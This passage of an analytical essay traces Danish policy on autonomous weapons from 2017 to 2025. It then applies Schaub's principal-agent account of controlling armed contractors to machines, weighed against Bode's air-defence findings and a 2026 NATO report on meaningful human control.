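The two also turned the report into a paper for the annual conference of the International Studies Association. The Centre for Military Studies lists the conference as taking place in Baltimore from 22 to 25 February 2017, the week the report came out. On the day of the report's publication, the Danish engineering newspaper *Ingeniøren* ran two articles by Steffen McGhie. The headline of one was that Denmark lacked a policy on autonomous weapons. The other covered the response of the defence minister, Claus Hjort Frederiksen, and its headline was that a Danish policy on combat robots would have to wait.

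Official interest continued after the minister's response. Schaub presented the report to the defence ministry in Copenhagen on 14 March, according to the Centre for Military Studies' record of the talk. Two days later, DIIS published *Killer Robots* (2017), the paper by Johannes Lang and Robin May Schott that used the stricter meaning of "out of the loop".

Formal UN talks on autonomous weapons began in late 2017, and DIIS (2018) lists a Danish news item from that December about criticism of Denmark for skipping the meeting. In *Denmark should speak up about lethal autonomous weapons* (2018), published in March, DIIS urged the government to join the talks. It pointed to Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland as small countries that had used the first meeting to encourage debate about ethics, and suggested that Denmark support mandatory and more open reviews of new weapons. Schaub and Kristoffersen's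 remedy was mainly about decisions inside the Danish government, but the two proposals could have supported each other, because a country without its own policy has little to contribute to such talks.

### Later Danish reports

Researchers linked to the University of Copenhagen returned to the subject in 2021, mainly as a matter of law. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Yde's *Autonome våbensystemer i danske våbenscreeninger* examines how Denmark carries out these checks, including what counts as a new weapon and how much testing a review needs. The University of Copenhagen's English summary, *Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons systems in Danish weapons reviews*, concludes that Denmark should adjust its review procedure. The behaviour of autonomous weapons is harder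 to assess in advance because they are complex and, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. The proposal would strengthen one part of the process that Schaub and Kristoffersen wanted, but a legal review of a particular weapon is narrower than a national policy.

Six years after their report, Denmark still had no policy on autonomous weapons. In May 2023, the Centre for Military Studies' *International Humanitarian Law and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* described the country as "largely" silent on the subject, unlike its main allies. The United States, Australia and France had announced research and development programmes, while Germany had publicly opposed such weapons. Trabucco pointed out that Denmark had joined the US-led AI Partnership for Defense without saying where it stood on autonomous weapons. Her first recommendation in the 2023 report was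 to formulate a policy. She warned that without a position, Denmark risked falling behind its partners in future discussions.

Trabucco also raised a difficulty for the argument from institutions, since part of the value of a chain of command is that someone answers for what goes wrong. She found that the doctrine of command responsibility would be hard to apply to autonomous weapons, and that courts were unlikely to convict individual operators except under very specific conditions. Officials who bought an unreliable weapon might face prosecution, and the state itself would run a greater risk of being held responsible. A captain could therefore have formal authority over the frigate's gun and still not be legally answerable when it went wrong. For this reason, she gave close attention to purchasing in her proposals, including repeated testing as a system develops.

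By 2025 the centre had moved from studying weapons to studying software that helps commanders plan and choose targets. Trabucco and Larsen reviewed published material and interviewed seven experts from the armed forces and industry in Denmark and the United States. They found that Danish use of such software was at an early stage. The army was working with Systematic, a Danish company, on a tool to help brigades and battalions produce orders faster. Trabucco and Larsen recommended using such software more widely and giving commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to judge its advice responsibly. They also wanted the government to check whether the Danish Defence Act needed changes to cover these systems' access to civilian data. The Centre for Military Studies (2025) presented the report in October, emphasising updated legislation and clear arrangements for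 keeping a human in the loop.

It is unclear whether Denmark has adopted a policy on autonomous weapons since 2023. Trabucco and Larsen's account of Danish developments covers software, contracts and officers' education, but no such policy. There is little sign that the 2017 report shaped the later work. Trabucco's 2023 memo suggests two publications from 2021 as further reading on military technology, one of them Yde's, but not Schaub and Kristoffersen's report. The bibliography of the 2025 report does not include it either. Trabucco may have called for a policy simply because Denmark still lacked one.

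## Controlling those who use force: from contractors to machines

Schaub had already spent years studying how governments control people who use force for them, especially armed contractors, when he and Kristoffersen relied on institutions to keep people in control of weapons. In 2019 he wrote about autonomous weapons in terms of principals and agents, a framework that also suits contractors.

### Principals and agents

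A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may have different information or goals. Suppose a government hires a security firm to guard its diplomats in a war zone. The government wants to keep the diplomats safe without turning the local population against it. The firm also wants a profit, and its guards want to get home alive. When a car approaches a convoy, the guards see how it moves and decide whether to shoot. Officials in the capital hear about it later, mostly from the guards.

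The government can limit the problem by selecting firms with good records, instructing them through contracts and rules on when to shoot, monitoring their work, and sanctioning those that misbehave. The penalty needed to deter misconduct depends on how likely inspectors are to notice it. If a firm can save $1 million by skipping training and expects inspectors to notice one time in ten, cheating pays unless the penalty exceeds $10 million. If inspectors would notice half the time, a penalty just above $2 million is enough.

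Some of the problem always remains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided its costs into three parts: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on binding itself to good behaviour, and the loss when the agent's decisions still differ from what the principal would have chosen. When a government delegates force, those decisions may kill civilians.

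Erik Prince, the former president of the American firm Blackwater, wrote in 2008 that the firm's government contract had dozens of pages of requirements and specified the guards' training hour by hour. Yet Blackwater guards had shot 17 Iraqi civilians in September 2007. Schaub and Franke write in *Contractors as Military Professionals?*, an article from the winter of 2009–10, that the State and Defense Departments then tightened their oversight of armed contractors in Iraq, and that the Iraqi government revoked contractors' immunity from local law in January 2009. If Prince's description is accurate, detailed instructions could not make up for weak monitoring and sanctions.

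Sanctions are also less effective when the principal cannot do without the agent. In 2009 the Pentagon had more contractors than troops in Afghanistan, so it could hardly have dismissed them all at once. According to a review published by ISSF (2017), a forum for security scholars, the political scientist Charles Mahoney argues that market structure affects whether contracting firms meet their obligations. Software can create a similar dependence. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that once AI has replaced human expertise, officials may find it hard to take the task back.

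### Are contractors professionals?

While Schaub was still at the Air War College, he and Volker Franke, a scholar of conflict management, wrote an article asking whether armed contractors resemble military officers as a profession. His author's note lists civil-military relations and coercion among his research subjects. The comparison with officers matters for control because a government can leave more to agents who share its aims and answer to a common discipline. American troops on active duty are subject to military law at all times. Schaub and Franke wrote that contractors have divided loyalties at best, since they answer to their employer rather than directly to the government.

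In August and September 2008 they surveyed 160 officers at three Air University schools, 126 of them from the Air Force. They could not survey contractors who were deployed at the time because the contracts prohibited it, so an association of American police officers who had worked abroad for private firms emailed its 1,400 active members. Of these, 223 completed the survey in spring 2009.

| Statement | Contractors who agreed | Officers who agreed |
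|---|---|---|
| Contractors should never perform certain military functions | 78.0% | 95.6% |
| Contractors do their jobs more effectively than uniformed personnel could | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| Contractors in combat roles should count as military professionals | 51.4% | 32.3% |
| Using contractors in combat roles is compatible with the military ethos | 46.0% | 15.0% |

Most officers rejected contractors in combat, but almost a third would describe contractors who fought as professionals. Schaub and Franke also reported that 75% of officers thought civilians should not engage in combat. That figure comes from an open question about which functions to reserve for the military. Only 87 officers answered it, and the 66 who opposed civilians in combat were 41% of the whole sample.

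The contractors ranked nine possible motives for taking the work. Three-quarters put new challenges among their top three, and only a quarter put higher pay there. Schaub and Franke concluded that profit was not the main motive. But people may be reluctant to admit they work for money, and 69% did rank higher pay among their top six. The sample is also weak evidence about guards like Blackwater's, because all the respondents had a police background and 77% gave advice or training, while only 31% said their job involved fighting or security protection.

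Schaub and Franke called their results preliminary. They described armed contractors as at best a "semi-profession" and wanted the government to limit outsourcing to noncombat roles and encourage the industry to adopt professional standards. Schaub wrote a second article alone, using answers from 260 officers, about 39% of those eligible. These officers did not regard armed contractors as fellow professionals either, though some of their answers were again ambivalent. Air Force officers were still overrepresented because the other services' schools had refused him access.

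By 2016 he had widened his focus from what contractors are like to how states control them. *Private Military and Security Contractors: Controlling the Corporate Warrior* (Schaub and Kelty, 2016) brought together political scientists, sociologists and lawyers. It examines how far South Africa, the United States, Canada, Britain and Israel monitor and discipline the firms they use. Other chapters cover contractors' identity, the industry's attempts to regulate itself and the emerging international rules.

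Schaub wrote or co-wrote four of the fourteen chapters in *Private Military and Security Contractors*. One of his co-authors on industry norms was Doug Brooks, a former president of the industry's trade association, according to the book's contributors' list. Brooks knew the association from the inside but also had a reason to present self-regulation favourably. The book treats control as the combined product of many formal and informal mechanisms, so control does not depend on the industry alone. A firm that escapes prosecution may still lose a contract or its standing in the association.

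### The autonomous warrior

Schaub (2019) published *Controlling the Autonomous Warrior* in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies* in June 2019, shortly before he left Copenhagen. According to its abstract, governments do not have to start from scratch with weapons that have autonomous functions. As weapons gained range and lethality over the centuries, states and their armed forces became better at controlling violence and directing it towards political purposes, and they adapted the relations between principals and agents.

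Bombing illustrates the point, though the example is not Schaub's. A commander cannot watch a bomber crew hundreds of kilometres away, so an air force approves targets beforehand, gives the crew rules for attacking and studies images of the damage afterwards. Schaub argues that air forces have achieved "substantial and effective control" over distance, speed and lethality. He expects autonomous systems to change command and control most visibly in air forces, and he expects those changes to spread to other forces later.

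He proposes two approaches to controlling machines as they become able to replace people. The agent-centred approach treats a machine's emergent behaviour, which its designers did not directly specify, as akin to human judgement. If a drone took an unplanned route around a hill, for example, a commander using this approach would ask whether the route served the mission and obeyed the rules, as with a pilot who improvised, rather than assume that the drone had malfunctioned.

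The institutional approach makes a machine's decisions easier to understand, question, monitor and audit. In the same example, the drone would record what its sensors detected and which routes it rejected. Investigators could query that record, and auditors could compare it with records of other flights to see whether the drone often behaved this way. Schaub argues that the two approaches together can improve meaningful human control, as earlier adaptations did.

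"Agent" has two senses in this argument. One is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. The other comes from computer science, where an autonomous agent is often a program that chooses how to act using only information from its environment, according to *Secret Agent Man* in War on the Rocks. A drone can be an agent in both senses, but it cannot bear responsibility as a soldier does.

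A machine also departs from its principal's wishes for different reasons than a contractor, which may cut corners to earn a profit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the principal cannot write down its objective completely, and the machine acts on information that the principal never sees. An order to attack armoured vehicles, for instance, may omit what to do about one carrying wounded soldiers.

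The article's title closely echoes the subtitle of the 2016 book, replacing "corporate" with "autonomous". Both works concern how states control those who use force for them, and both give monitoring a large role. Schaub may have carried his ideas over from the book to the article. The 2017 report's bibliography supports this inference, but the article's abstract does not mention contractors.

Recent American experience partly supports his forecast about air forces. The US Air Force is changing its flying publications to accommodate autonomous aircraft, and one of its commands has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for drones meant to fly with crewed fighters, according to War on the Rocks. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* considers whether such drones should take orders from a pilot in a nearby aircraft or from a command centre. This does not show that air forces are changing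 before armies and navies, since warships had guns with fully automatic tracking and targeting by the late 1970s.

The same War on the Rocks article exposes a gap in the agent-centred approach. The Air Force gives operators no guidance on how to judge whether a drone that surprises them is "smart or broken". Without it, an operator who takes surprising behaviour as a sign of the drone's judgement might defer to a faulty sensor.

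### Punishment and responsibility

Schaub's comparison between human and artificial agents seems much weaker if sanctions are one of a principal's main tools, because a government can jail a guard or bankrupt a firm but cannot punish a missile. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that economists and lawyers developed their theories of agency around humans, and argues that the usual ways of steering agents may be harder to apply to AI.

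Governments can still sanction the people and companies behind the machine. A manufacturer that hides failed tests will respond to a large fine much as the security firm in the earlier example would. To control the machine itself, governments can use human review and built-in limits on what it can do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how AI agents could be monitored through explanations and records of their actions and permissions, which is close to Schaub's institutional approach.

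The objection also overstates how reliably human agents face punishment. Before 2009, contractors in Iraq had immunity from local law. One officer in the 2008 survey complained of seeing too many contractors "get away with killing or beating civilians".

Responsibility is harder to replace than deterrence. If a weapon kills someone by mistake, the family is owed an answer by a person, even if punishing that person would not prevent another death. According to an overview on the website Rethinking SLIC, the nearest person who could be liable may be only remotely connected to the harm. Trabucco found a similar difficulty with command responsibility.

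*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes setting the limits of trust in a system beforehand, in an explicit contract. After an incident, a legal review could compare what the system did with what the contract allowed. This would connect the outcome to decisions by identifiable people, though the paper acknowledges that a contract may not fully explain emergent behaviour.

Schaub's agent-centred approach would treat a machine's emergent behaviour like judgement. Commanders trust an officer's judgement partly because the officer has years of education, can explain a decision and may lose a career over a bad one. With a machine, they have only its test results and records, which the institutional approach has to supply. The comparison is therefore safe only if those records are good and a named person has accepted responsibility for how much discretion the machine gets.

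### Whether control has kept up

Schaub is optimistic because, in the history he describes, control improved along with weapons. Ingvild Bode, who studies how military practice shapes international norms, gives a less reassuring account of air defence. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces its automation to the 1960s, when designers feared that crews could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. As machines took over tasks, operators became supervisors who might have little to do until they suddenly had seconds to decide, and they found the more complex systems harder to understand.

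Bode finds that such problems contributed to air defence crews shooting down three civilian airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and friendly aircraft in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In each case, a person was still formally part of the decision.

Newer weapons add uncertainty about where and when an attack will happen. Loitering munitions are expendable drones that hover, search for a target and explode on impact. Bode and Watts examined models for use against people that could stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. At launch, the operator may not know exactly what the drone will attack. Bode's analysis also covers software that helps commanders choose targets, since people may trust its output too readily. Bode and Watts warned in 2021 that reduced control could become the accepted standard. Bode concludes that it has, though states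 never intended this.

Five failures cannot show how often air defence systems go wrong, or whether crews with less automated weapons would have done better. Bode also has stronger evidence about what operators can do than about what institutions can do. Schaub could reply, as in the 2017 report, that people exercise much of the control before an attack. Bode's recommendations are partly consistent with that view. They include specifying what each person involved should accomplish over a system's whole life, and drawing on research from other safety-critical fields.

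That reply leaves the historical claim in doubt. States can adapt to a weapon by controlling it better or by expecting less control, and they may keep using it in either case. A government would need a standard set in advance, such as how often operators should reject a false target, to tell which had happened.

It would also need to apply the standard early. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, a European Research Council article on research the council funded, Bode says that designers often determine how far people can understand and question a system's output. Once the system is in use, there are limits to what anyone can change. If an auditing programme begins after delivery, auditors may find that the weapon never recorded the information they need.

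### NATO's report on human control

By 2026 NATO's researchers were also treating control as a matter for institutions as well as operators. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes a report that the alliance's Science and Technology Organization released on 14 January. The report identifies 17 possible methods of keeping control, from design practices and measures of operators' awareness to organisational training. The methods apply at different stages of a system's life, and the researchers connect them in a model that runs from the individual operator to society.

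NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* also distinguishes control in real time from control beforehand, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. These distinctions allow for Schaub's view that an institution can control a weapon through earlier decisions. They also help state Bode's worry precisely, which is that an armed force may have many people controlling a weapon beforehand but nobody able to control it in real time.

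According to Nordic Defence Sector, the researchers found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but not on what it requires. They offer no universal solution. A government could therefore adopt several of the 17 methods and still not know whether it had enough control.

Allied operations complicate matters further because the standard theory, as *Artificial Intelligence in Government* notes, assumes a unified principal that can set the terms of delegation, and NATO has 32 member governments. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that the allies have largely made their machines work together but have not settled whose authority governs them. If two allies share a system that proposes a lethal attack faster than anyone can properly review it, and only one of them would permit the attack, it is unclear whose rule applies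 and who is accountable. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field such a system.
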